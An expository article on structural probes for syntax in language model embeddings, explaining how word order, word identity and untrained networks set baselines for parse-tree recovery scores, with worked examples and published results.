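# Baselines for recovering parse trees from embeddings: word order, word identity and untrained networks

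## Parse trees, structural probes and the need for a baseline

A structural probe is a small supervised model that predicts a sentence's parse tree from a language model's vectors for the words in that sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They recovered about four fifths of the edges in English dependency trees from the vectors of BERT, which had never received a tree as input. Many researchers have since taken such results as evidence that language models learn syntax from raw text.

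However, a probe can recover many of those edges even if the network has learned no syntax. Linking every word to its neighbour yields nearly half of them. Some words attach to the same kinds of partner wherever they occur, so a vector that encodes only a word's identity also helps predict edges. A neural network with random weights mixes each word's vector with those of the surrounding words, so it combines word order and identity before any training. A probe's score is hard to interpret without baselines that measure how well it does with each of these sources alone.

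### Parse trees

Linguists commonly draw the structure of a sentence as a tree in one of two ways. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows both for the sentence *I prefer the morning flight through Denver*. A phrase-structure tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In this example, *the morning flight through Denver* is a noun phrase, *prefer* combines with it to form a verb phrase, and *I* combines with that verb phrase to form the sentence. The words are at the tips of the branches, and every phrase has its own node.

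Every node in a dependency tree is a word, and every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. In the example, *prefer* is the root, *I* and *flight* attach to *prefer*, *the*, *morning* and *Denver* attach to *flight*, and *through* attaches to *Denver*. Each word except the root has one edge to its head, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 edges, and exactly one path connects any two words. A label on each edge gives the grammatical relation, such as subject or object.

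The tree distance between the two words is the number of edges on that path. Their linear distance is the difference between their positions in the sentence, so adjacent words have distance 1. The two distances often differ. *Prefer* and *flight* are three positions apart but joined by a single edge. *The* and *morning* are adjacent but two edges apart, since both are attached to *flight*.

Researchers take their reference trees, or gold trees, from treebanks, which are collections of parsed sentences. The *Wall Street Journal* section of the Penn Treebank is the usual test bed for English. The treebank contains phrase-structure trees, which researchers convert by rule into a dependency format called Stanford Dependencies. Universal Dependencies, a newer community standard, covers more than 100 languages with 37 relations. In Universal Dependencies, a preposition depends on its noun, as in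 the Denver example, whereas in Stanford Dependencies the noun depends on the preposition. A gold tree is therefore correct relative to a particular format, and a probe learns the conventions of the format it is trained on.

### Word vectors, with and without context

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe use static embeddings, which depend only on the word itself, so *store* has the same vector in every sentence. A contextual model takes the whole sentence as input and returns a vector for each word that also depends on the other words.

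The two contextual models in the 2019 study were ELMo, a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions, and BERT, a transformer, whose attention mechanism lets each position use information from every other. In both models, each layer turns the vectors from the layer below into new ones, and a probe can use the vectors from any layer. ELMo's input layer holds static embeddings built from each word's characters, while BERT's already adds a vector for the word's position.

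Encoding a tree could help such a model predict text. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. The sentence contains the unbroken string *the store was out of food*, but it is the chef who was out of food. A model that links *chef* to *was* across the five words between them can better predict what the next sentence will be about. Training may therefore favour syntax, and the probe is a tool for testing whether the model in fact learned it.

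### How the probe works

Parse trees are discrete and word vectors are continuous, so the method needs a quantity that both have. Hewitt and Manning chose distance. The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the undirected tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are its edges. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, state this as a one-to-one correspondence between undirected trees and tables of distances. If distances between word vectors matched tree distances, the vectors would encode the parse tree.

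Raw vectors would hardly match, since they also carry meaning, tense and much else. The probe therefore applies a linear map B to the vectors first, and B can stretch the directions that matter for syntax and shrink the rest. Write hᵢ for the vector of the i-th word. The predicted distance between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

that is, the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after the map. The language model stays frozen, and one B serves every word of every sentence. Training adjusts B by gradient descent to make the following loss as small as possible, where d(i, j) is the gold tree distance and n the length of the sentence:

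sum over sentences of (1/n²) × sum over word pairs of | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The loss covers all pairs of words, including those far apart in the tree. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating it.

For a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words and then takes the minimum spanning tree, which connects the n words with n − 1 edges that have the smallest possible total distance. Prim's algorithm finds this tree by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the shortest edge that reaches a word still outside the tree. As Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out, only the order of the distances matters, so the probe can return the correct tree even if every distance is wrong.

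This last step always returns a tree, even from noise. A tree drawn at random over n words links any given pair with probability 2/n, so for a sentence of 20 words it would score 10% on average.

The edges of a spanning tree have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. This probe learns another linear map, under which the squared length of a word's vector approximates its depth. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root, and the deeper word on each edge is the dependent.

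### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than plain distance but left the reason open. A four-word sentence shows why. In *Dogs often chase cats*, the root is *chase*, and the other three words attach directly to it. If *chase* is at the point (0, 0, 0), *dogs* at (1, 0, 0), *often* at (0, 1, 0) and *cats* at (0, 0, 1), every edge has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The path from *dogs* to *cats* takes one step along the first axis and one along the third, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of edges on the path.

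The same construction works for longer paths. If we insert *small* before *cats*, we can add a fourth axis and place *small* one unit step from *cats* along it. The path from *dogs* to *small* then has three perpendicular unit steps, so the squared distance is 3. The squared length of each vector also equals the word's depth in the tree: 0 for *chase*, 1 for *cats* and 2 for *small*.

Plain distance cannot do this even for the four-word version. *Dogs* and *cats* would have to be 2 apart, with *chase* at distance 1 from each, so *chase* would have to be at the midpoint between them. For the same reason, *chase* would have to be at the midpoint between *dogs* and *often*. *Often* and *cats* would then be at the same point, although the tree puts them two edges apart.

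Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that any tree of n nodes fits exactly into n − 1 dimensions under squared distance, while under plain distance only unbranched chains fit. They also noted that giving each edge a random vector produces almost the right distances, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The theorem shows that such a space can hold trees, but leaves open whether a given model represents them this way. When Coenen and colleagues measured BERT's vectors after applying the probe's map, edges that should all have squared length 1 averaged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

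### Scoring the result

The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of gold edges that the predicted tree contains, ignoring direction. If the prediction for *Dogs often chase cats* joins each word to the next, it gets *often–chase* and *chase–cats* right and *dogs–often* wrong, for a UUAS of two thirds. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, divide all correct edges in the corpus by all gold edges, so every edge counts equally regardless of sentence length.

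The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the correct head. It is stricter than UUAS because the direction of each edge matters. If a tree had all the right edges for the example but had *cats* as its root, its UUAS would be 100% but its UAS would be 50%, because *cats* and *chase* would have the wrong heads.

Hewitt and Manning reported three further measures:

- Distance correlation takes each word in turn and compares the predicted ranking of the other words, from near to far, with the true one. The figure is a Spearman rank correlation, averaged first over sentences of equal length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.
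- Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the depth probe gives the true root the smallest depth.
- Depth correlation compares the predicted and true ordering of the words by depth.

They left punctuation out of UUAS and root accuracy, and not everyone does.

Which probe scores higher can depend on the metric. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the structural probe's matrix B, with the same number of parameters, but trained it with an ordinary parser's loss, which penalises wrong trees instead of wrong distances. On multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. Both used the same vectors, so a probe's score reflects the training objective and the metric as well as the model.

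*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) introduced DepProbe, which adds a second linear map that predicts each word's relation label, including "root". DepProbe starts the tree at the word most likely to be the root and points every edge away from it. The resulting trees are labelled and directed, so they can be scored with UAS.

### The 2019 experiment

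Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank in the Stanford Dependencies format and scored them on its test section. Vigneaux and colleagues counted 47,332 edges between words in that section, excluding punctuation. Four of the probes' inputs were baselines, which Hewitt and Manning chose to be useful for training a parser but unable to parse on their own.

The chain baseline links each word to the next. ELMo0 is ELMo's input layer, whose static embeddings contain no information about position or context. Decay0 replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the ELMo0 vectors in the sentence, and the weight halves with each position further from the word. Proj0 passes the ELMo0 vectors through a recurrent layer of the same kind and size as ELMo's, but with random weights. The other four inputs are trained layers of ELMo and BERT.

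| Input to the probe | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root accuracy (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain baseline | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo0 (static embeddings) | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decay0 (distance-weighted average) | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Proj0 (random recurrent layer) | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
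| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

Every trained layer beats every baseline on every measure, and the smallest UUAS gap, between ELMo's first layer and Proj0, is 17 points. Hewitt and Manning concluded that the probe does not simply learn to parse on top of any informative input. Their main evidence was that ELMo0 and Decay0 do little or no better than the chain.

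The chain gets almost half the edges but almost never the root, while static embeddings get barely a quarter of the edges but identify the root in more than half the sentences. Word order and word identity evidently help recover different parts of the tree. Proj0, which has both, scores higher than either baseline on all four measures. Hewitt and Manning called it "surprisingly strong" and found mostly simple departures from the chain when they inspected its trees.

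These figures are early, but the design is still in use. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated it on the Penn Treebank's development section, with a map into 64 dimensions, and reported a peak UUAS of 0.815 for BERT-base, 0.776 for GPT-2 and 0.783 for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. Size alone has not raised the score. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained the same kind of probe on 13 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, using an English web treebank in Universal Dependencies. Their scores are not comparable with those of 2019 because the sentences and the annotation both differ, and the chain baseline for one treebank does not predict the baseline for another.

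### Why a score needs a baseline

The difficulty arises because the probe's map, B, is trained on tens of thousands of parsed sentences rather than taken from the language model. At full size for BERT-large, B has 1024 × 1024 entries, more than a million adjustable numbers. A supervised model of this kind will use anything in its input that correlates with tree distance. Stanford NLP concedes that a probe can show only whether a model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract, not whether the model learned syntax. Chen and Chin warn that an expressive enough probe can score well by fitting the mapping from vectors to trees itself, with little help from structure already in the vectors.

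Two features of the structural probe limit the danger. First, its map B is linear, and Hewitt and Manning found that mapping into more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain in UUAS, so most of the million numbers are unnecessary. Second, B acts on each word separately, so it cannot combine information from neighbouring words or count positions, and any context reflected in the distances must already be in the vectors. This second limit makes comparison informative, because the same probe trained on vectors that lack learned syntax can recover edges only by learning from supervision how to use the other information in those vectors.

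Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of RoBERTa trained on text with its words in random order, and UUAS peaked at 9.3%, about what random trees would get. That is surprisingly low, because a model trained on shuffled sentences still distinguishes one word from another, and ELMo0 reached 26.8% on word identity alone. This single result is weak evidence that word statistics contribute nothing.

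Word order is the simplest of the three sources. The chain baseline needs no vectors or training, and comparing a probe with it shows how much better the probe does than linking neighbouring words. This comparison matters because probes favour short links. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and found that the probe was more likely to connect words that were closer together in the sentence. It was still far more accurate than the chain baseline, and than distances between the raw vectors with no trained map.

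A baseline on static embeddings controls for word identity. It discounts the part of a probe's accuracy that comes from regularities that hold in any sentence, such as the tendency of *the* to depend on a noun. Some of this knowledge is learned, since the embeddings are trained and may well encode parts of speech, but none of it concerns how the words of a particular sentence fit together.

The third source is random mixing. A network whose layers have random weights still passes information between positions, so each output vector carries traces of the neighbouring words and their order, which the supervised map can use. Proj0 is the baseline that controls for this. It is only partly untrained, because it puts random layers on top of trained ELMo embeddings (random contextualisation); a network with random weights throughout is a harsher control. All three baselines can recover some of the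 same edges, such as the one between *the* and the noun right after it, so their scores cannot be added together and subtracted from BERT's 82.5.

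## What word order alone recovers

The chain baseline measures how much of a parse tree a probe can recover from word order alone. Its score is best compared with the lower score a random tree would get.

### The chance floor

Even a tree drawn at random contains a few gold edges. A sentence of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, and a tree links n − 1 of them. If every possible tree is equally likely, every pair has the same probability of forming an edge:

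(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n

The gold tree also has n − 1 edges, so a random tree contains 2(n − 1)/n of them on average. That number is slightly below two, however long the sentence is. The expected UUAS therefore falls with length, from 50% for four words to 20% for ten and 5% for forty.

Vigneaux and colleagues score 33,686 edges in the development section of the Penn Treebank, which has about 1,700 sentences. Each sentence has one more word than it has edges, so the average length is about 20.8 words without punctuation. If every sentence had this length, random trees would contain an average of 1.90 gold edges per sentence, or about 3,240 in all, for a UUAS of 0.096. Sentence lengths vary, which lowers the figure slightly because very short sentences contribute clearly fewer than two edges and very long ones contribute at most two. The random-tree floor is therefore a little over 0.09.

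The same floor applies to a baseline from Diego-Simón and colleagues, which gives every pair of words a random distance and then takes the minimum spanning tree. The procedure treats all pairs alike, so each pair still forms an edge with probability 2/n, even though not all trees are equally likely.

### The chain baseline

The chain links each pair of adjacent words and no others, so its UUAS is the share of gold edges that join adjacent words. On the Penn Treebank test section, that share is 48.9%, about five times the floor.

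A sentence from Collins (1996), in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*, shows which edges these are: *John Smith, the president of IBM, announced his resignation yesterday*. Without the commas it has ten words, and in Stanford Dependencies it has these nine edges:

| Gold edge | Relation | Linear distance | In the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John – Smith | part of a name | 1 | yes |
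| Smith – announced | subject | 5 | no |
| the – president | determiner | 1 | yes |
| president – Smith | apposition | 2 | no |
| of – president | preposition | 1 | yes |
| IBM – of | object of the preposition | 1 | yes |
| his – resignation | possessor | 1 | yes |
| resignation – announced | object | 2 | no |
| yesterday – announced | time | 3 | no |

The chain contains five of the nine edges, for a UUAS of 56%. Its other four links, *Smith–the*, *IBM–announced*, *announced–his* and *resignation–yesterday*, each join the end of one phrase to the start of the next. The chain does well inside small phrases, but it misses all three edges that attach something to the main verb.

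The chain misses an edge when even one short word separates the two words it joins, as *the* separates *Smith* from *president* and *his* separates *announced* from *resignation*. Collins's statistics suggest that such cases are common. His parser reduces every simple noun phrase (one that contains no other noun phrase) to its head word. In the *Wall Street Journal* sentences he used for training, 74.2% of the remaining dependencies join adjacent words, 86.3% span at most two positions and 95.6% at most five. In the example, the reduction leaves *Smith president of IBM announced resignation yesterday*, and the chain then contains four of the six edges. It loses three easy edges inside noun phrases but gains the two that *the* and *his* had blocked.

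Collins's 74.2% and the chain's 48.9% are measured on different edges under different annotation rules, so they are only roughly comparable. The gap still suggests that a method able to find simple noun phrases could do considerably better than the chain, but finding them requires some information about the words beyond their positions.

The chain can match a parse tree completely only if no word in the tree has more than two edges, because a word has at most two neighbours. In this sentence, *Smith*, *president* and *announced* each have three edges, so at least two edges must join words that are not adjacent, whatever the word order. The best order of these ten words would give the chain seven of the nine edges.

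### How long dependencies are

Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2022), in *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances*, measured linear distances in 995 sentences translated into 20 languages. The English version has 17,711 edges in Universal Dependencies, with an average distance of 2.53 and a maximum of 31. In all 20 languages, the curve that best describes how the probability of an edge falls with distance has two parts, a steep fall over the first few words and a gentler one after that. For English, each additional word lowers the probability by about 45% up to a distance of six, and by about 26% beyond that.

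Their fitted curve implies the English shares in the table below. For comparison, the last column gives the expected shares for a 19-word sentence, about the average length in the English sample, with the words in random order and the tree unchanged. Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho give the probability of distance d in that case as 2(n − d)/[n(n − 1)], where n is the number of words.

| Linear distance | English, fitted curve (%) | Random order, 19 words (%) |
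|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5–6 | 6 | 16 |
| 7 or more | 6 | 46 |

For d = 1 the formula gives 2/n, which is also the chance floor. The chain would therefore score no better than a random tree on shuffled sentences, so its whole advantage comes from the way people order words.

The 44% for adjacent words is lower than the 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, but the texts and the annotation both differ. The annotation alone has a sizeable effect. When Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho used a scheme that makes prepositions and auxiliaries heads, the average dependency distance in English fell from 2.53 to 2.12.

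Distances also vary widely between relations. For each relation in the Penn Treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues report the distance within which 90% of its edges fall. This distance is 1 for verb particles (*give up*), the possessive *'s* and fixed expressions, so the chain contains at least 90% of those edges. It is 2 for adjectives and auxiliaries, 3 for determiners, 4 for direct objects, 7 for subjects, 13 for coordinated words and 17 for adverbial clauses. Most of the long edges therefore connect clauses or large phrases.

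#### Why most of them are short

Linguists call the preference for short edges dependency length minimisation. According to *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026), the generally accepted reason is that short dependencies make language easier to produce and understand. A listener who hears *Smith* has to remember it until *announced* arrives, and a longer wait makes the two harder to connect.

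The evidence that languages prefer short dependencies comes from comparing real sentences with shuffled ones. *The Grammar Does the Work* (Gerdes, 2026) makes this comparison for 122 languages. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 conceived, coded and wrote the study under Gerdes's editorial oversight. The study shuffles each sentence 20 times, keeps the tree fixed and measures the distances again. Average distances in the real sentences range from 1.44 to 3.67 across languages, and a typical language has 41% of the distance expected by chance. *The optimality of syntactic dependency distances* (2020) reports significantly short dependencies in 91 of 92 languages. The exception is Warlpiri, an Australian language.

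Memory limits may also explain why the curve has two parts. Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho found that the curve becomes less steep after four or five words on average, and they suggest that people process words in chunks of about that size. Edges within a chunk would then follow the steep part of the curve, and edges between chunks would follow the gentler part. Their data fit this account but do not test it directly, because they include no measurements of memory.

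Grammar enforces much of the preference. Gerdes separates function words, such as determiners, prepositions and auxiliaries, from content words. Edges that attach function words average 1.71 positions across languages, against 2.87 for other edges, and they are shorter in all 122 languages. An English speaker has little choice about where to put *the*, but can put *yesterday* at either end of a sentence. Consistent branching also shortens dependencies. In Collins's analysis of *John likes to go to University of Pennsylvania*, each word combines with everything that follows it, and every dependency joins two neighbours.

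The preference weakens in very short sentences and sometimes reverses. In four-word sentences from the Czech, French and Spanish samples, Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho found no tendency in either direction. For such sentences, the chain has little or no advantage over a random tree, which gets half of the edges right.

### Probes trained on positions alone

The chain is a fixed rule, whereas a probe has to learn its distances from vectors. If each word's vector encodes only the word's position in the sentence, it is easy to construct a linear probe that reproduces the chain exactly.

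Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be unit vectors at right angles to one another, and represent position i by the sum of the first i of them:

pᵢ = e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ

The vectors for positions 3 and 5 differ by e₄ + e₅, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is 2. In general, all the terms up to the smaller position cancel, and one term remains for each step between the two positions:

‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² = |i − j|

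This is the construction that fits any tree into space under squared distance, applied to an unbranched tree.

The simplest way to encode a position is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the i-th place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix B by this vector picks out the i-th column of B, so it is enough to make that column equal to pᵢ. For four positions the matrix is

```
1 1 1 1
0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1
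0 0 0 1
```

A structural probe with this B predicts the linear distance between any two words. A suitable B exists for any position vectors that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, because a linear map can send such vectors to any chosen points.

Any predicted distance that increases with |i − j| leads to the chain, even if it does not equal |i − j|. If a minimum spanning tree linked words 3 and 6, removing that link would split the tree into two parts, with word 3 in one and word 6 in the other. Somewhere along the sequence 3, 4, 5, 6, two neighbours would then be in different parts. Linking them would reconnect the tree with a smaller total distance, so the original tree was not minimal. The same argument rules out every link between words that are not adjacent. A single dimension is therefore enough. If B places word i at the number i on a line,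 the squared distance is (i − j)², and the minimum spanning tree is again the chain.

Hewitt and Manning write that a model that encodes word positions "should be able to meet this baseline". The construction supports this claim but does not guarantee that training will find such a map. The probe's loss penalises absolute errors, so the best prediction for two positions is roughly the median tree distance between the words that occupy them. For neighbours in English, this median is on the boundary between 1 and 2, since about half of them form an edge. Only about a quarter of the pairs two positions apart form an edge, so their median is at least 2 and may be exactly 2. If both medians are 2, placing neighbours closer together than words two positions apart does not reduce the loss. Chance variation in training would then determine which links enter the tree, and the probe could score below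 the chain.

#### The ceiling

A probe trained only on word positions predicts the same distance between positions 3 and 4, for example, in every sentence. It must therefore assign the same tree to all sentences of the same length, which strictly limits any improvement over the chain.

The four-word sentence *Dogs often chase cats* has gold edges between positions 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. *Dogs chase small cats*, also four words long, has gold edges between positions 1 and 2, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. The two trees share only the edge between positions 3 and 4. A tree over four words has three edges, so a single tree used for both sentences can match at most four of the six gold edges, which the chain already does.

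The best single tree for all sentences of a given length is the one whose edges are most often correct across the corpus. In English, 44% to 49% of neighbouring pairs form an edge, compared with about a quarter of pairs two positions apart. Replacing a link between neighbours with a longer one would raise the score only at positions where the longer link is correct more often, perhaps near the start of a sentence, where the same constructions recur. The best possible score from word order alone is therefore probably not much higher than that of the chain, which links each word to the next.

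No published experiment appears to have trained a tree probe on position embeddings alone. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) describes the reverse experiment, in which structural probes learn to predict a word's position, and the difference in position between two words, from a language model's vectors. That tests whether the vectors encode word order, but not how much of a parse tree a probe can recover from word order alone.

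Diego-Simón and colleagues use a baseline that comes closer, although it involves no training. They set the distance between two words to |i − j| plus random noise. If the noise for every pair is smaller than half a position, neighbours remain closer than all other pairs, and the recovered tree is still the chain. Larger noise replaces some links between neighbours with longer ones, which are correct less often. The noisy baseline can therefore score lower than the chain, and comparing a probe with it may overstate the probe's gain over word order.

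### How position enters a model's vectors

Language models differ in where they add information about position, and this determines what a probe can read at the input layer.

| Model | How the model represents position | What the input-layer vector depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | through the order in which it processes words | the word |
| BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | as a learned vector added to the word's vector | the word and its position |
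| DeBERTa-v3 | as relative positions inside attention | the word |
| ModernBERT, GPT-J | as rotations inside attention | the word |

GPT-2 has one learned vector zᵢ for each position and adds it to the word's own vector wᵢ. The probe's map then acts on both parts of the difference between two words:

B(wᵢ − wⱼ) + B(zᵢ − zⱼ)

If B sends the word part and the position part into directions at right angles, their squared lengths add, so the predicted distance is the sum of one distance based on word identity and another based on position. Such a probe could predict the chain's distances with adjustments for particular words, for instance by placing two determiners further apart. In practice the separation can only be approximate, because the vectors for tens of thousands of words fill much of the space that the position vectors also use.

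BERT also normalises each sum before its first attention layer, by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their spread. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that a probe can absorb most of this operation into B, but not the division, because the spread differs from word to word. They probe BERT's vectors before and after the position vector is added, which isolates what position contributes beyond word identity within a single model.

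BERT also splits rare words into pieces and assigns positions to the pieces instead of the words. Researchers usually handle this by averaging the vectors of a word's pieces, which averages their position vectors too. A word's average position increases from left to right, so a linear probe can still recover the chain.

Rotary encoding, used in GPT-J and ModernBERT, adds no position information to the input embeddings. An attention layer determines how much one word should draw on another by comparing a query vector computed from the first with a key vector computed from the second. Rotary encoding rotates each of these vectors by angles proportional to its word's position, so the words' positions affect the comparison only through the distance between them. If both words move three places to the right, both vectors rotate by the same additional angles and the comparison does not change.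 The layer discards the rotated queries and keys after use, and the vectors given to a probe are not rotated.

In GPT-J, position can affect a word's vector only after the first attention layer, whose output for each word is a mixture of word vectors weighted partly by how far away each word is. Two occurrences of *the* therefore have identical vectors at the input layer, and any structural probe puts them at distance 0. So comparing a middle layer of GPT-J with its input layer controls for word identity but not for word order. In GPT-2, the same comparison partly controls for both.

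The input-layer baseline controls for word order only to the extent that the probe can extract position from the input. This can fail, as it did for the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences. That model adds a learned position vector to every word, yet its UUAS is at the chance floor even at the input layer. Training on shuffled text does little to make position vectors useful, and any differences between them may have been too small relative to the word vectors for the probe to detect. The near-tie between the medians for neighbours and for words two apart may also have contributed. A low input-layer score therefore doesn't prove that word order contributes little, and the input-layer baseline cannot replace the chain baseline, which requires only the treebank.

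## What word identity alone recovers

Because static embeddings contain no information about position or context, Hewitt and Manning expected a probe to find no trees in ELMo0. The probe recovered 26.8% of the edges, about three times the score for random trees but little more than half the chain's score.

### One distance for each pair of words

Let w be the static vector of *the* and v that of *dog*. Neither vector ever changes, so the probe's predicted distance between the two words,

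‖B(w − v)‖²

is the same in every sentence. Training can only settle on one value for each pair of distinct words in the vocabulary. As with positions, the best value is roughly the median tree distance, here taken over all the training sentences that contain both words. The probe cannot set each of these values freely, because a single matrix B has to serve the whole vocabulary. That restriction has a benefit: a rare noun has a vector similar to those of other nouns, so B places it about as far from *the* as they are.

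*The dog chased the cat* shows what goes wrong. Its gold edges join each *the* to its own noun and both nouns to *chased*. The tree distance to *dog* is 1 from the first *the* and 3 from the second, but the probe has to predict the same number for both. Any number from 1 to 3 gives the same total error. Suppose that training has settled on these distances:

- 1 between a noun and a verb
- 2 between *the* and a noun
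- 2 between two different nouns
- 3 between *the* and a verb

A linear map can produce all of them at once by placing *chased* at (0, 0, 0), *dog* at (1, 0, 0), *cat* at (0, 1, 0) and *the* at (1, 1, 1).

If we ignore the capital letter, both copies of *the* are at the same point, so their distance is 0. The minimum spanning tree links them first, although they are four edges apart in the gold tree. It then correctly links *dog* and *cat* to *chased*. The last link has to connect the determiners to the other words. The four possible links between a *the* and a noun tie at distance 2, and two of them are correct. The predicted tree therefore contains two or three of the four gold edges, depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie, while the chain contains three.

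Better training would not solve the problem. As long as different words occupy different points, the link between two copies of the same word is shorter than any link between different words, and it always replaces a gold edge. A word that occurs five times in a sentence produces four such links.

Longer sentences also weaken the association between *the* and nouns. If a sentence has three determiners, each with its own noun, only three of the nine determiner–noun pairs are edges. The median distance for such pairs then rises above 1, and the probe no longer has clear evidence that determiners attach to nouns. Vigneaux and colleagues count 3,327 determiner edges in the development section of the Penn Treebank, or nearly two per sentence. Prepositions also recur within sentences, and edges involving a determiner or a preposition make up about a third of the total.

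### Why depth is easier than attachment

The same static vectors do much better on depth, with a root accuracy of 54.3% and a depth correlation of 0.56.

A depth probe on static vectors predicts the same depth for a word in every sentence, and a word's class largely determines its typical depth. Main verbs are at the top, their subjects and objects are one level down, and the determiners of those nouns are one level below that. In *The dog chased the cat*, the verb has depth 0, the nouns 1 and the determiners 2, so a static probe could get all five right.

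Static vectors encode word class. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers to predict parts of speech from several models' vectors. The classifier trained on ELMo's input layer, which has the same vectors as ELMo0, reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 90.4, against 96.7 with the full model.

A formula connects the two tasks. If a is the lowest word in the tree that is above both i and j, or is one of them, then

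d(i, j) = depth(i) + depth(j) − 2 · depth(a)

Word class gives a fair estimate of the first two terms. The third depends on how words attach, which determines where the branches of the two words meet. A probe that predicted only depth(i) + depth(j) would link every word directly to the root, because that is always the shortest link. For Collins's sentence about John Smith, this star around *announced* contains three of the nine gold edges, even with every depth correct, while the chain contains five. A real probe on static vectors can learn more than a star, but the example shows how vectors can predict depth well and still recover few edges.

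The Decay0 results support this explanation. Decay0 averages the ELMo0 vectors of nearby words, which adds information about position and nearly doubles UUAS but leaves root accuracy and depth correlation unchanged.

Word class does not determine which of several verbs is the root. The root is *chased* in *The dog that slept chased the cat* but *slept* in *The dog that chased the cat slept*. The two sentences contain the same words, so a static probe predicts the same root for both and is right for at most one of them.

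### Labels and heads in five languages

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) report a larger test that separates labels from attachment. They trained DepProbe on multilingual BERT, using Universal Dependencies treebanks for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. The probe's distance and label maps used vectors from layers 6 and 7, where the probe had worked best. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on the output of the model's embedding layer.

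Relation accuracy is the share of words given the correct label, whether or not their head is correct. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share of words given both the correct label and the correct head. Each cell below gives the input-layer score, then the middle-layer score.

| Language | Relation accuracy (%) | UAS (%) | LAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 66.1 / 82.8 | 43.3 / 63.1 | 29.9 / 55.5 |
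| English | 65.4 / 87.1 | 45.6 / 74.2 | 33.7 / 67.9 |
| French | 70.6 / 89.3 | 48.2 / 76.0 | 36.9 / 70.4 |
| German | 74.6 / 92.7 | 49.7 / 84.4 | 40.8 / 80.2 |
| Russian | 71.3 / 88.2 | 46.6 / 75.4 | 35.3 / 69.2 |

In English, the input layer reaches 75% of the middle layers' relation accuracy but only 61% of their UAS. Across the five languages, these ratios range from 75% to 81% for relation accuracy and from 59% to 69% for UAS. Arabic has the smallest UAS gap between the input and middle layers, at 19.8 points, mainly because its middle layers score low.

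UAS varies much less between languages at the input layer than in the middle layers. The German treebank has about 13 times as many training words as the English one, and German is 10.2 points ahead of English in the middle layers but only 4.1 points ahead at the input layer. Languages and treebanks differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the baseline's score is limited by a lack of information in the input layer rather than a lack of training data.

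#### Why labels are largely lexical

DepProbe's label classifier predicts each word's label from that word's vector alone. If the vector is static, the word receives the same label wherever it occurs, and the best choice is its most frequent label. This works well for function words. For example, *the* is nearly always a determiner. In the Penn Treebank, about a third of edges attach determiners, prepositions, auxiliaries, conjunctions and similar words, whose labels seldom vary.

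Nouns are harder to label. If we add *The cat chased the dog* to the earlier example, a static classifier can still label both determiners and the verb correctly in each sentence. But if it labels *dog* as a subject and *cat* as an object, it gets both nouns right in the first sentence and both wrong in the second. It labels eight of the ten words correctly, even though it cannot tell who chased whom. For attachment, the nouns are easier, because both attach to *chased* in either sentence. *The* is the easiest word to label but harder to attach, because it could belong to either noun.

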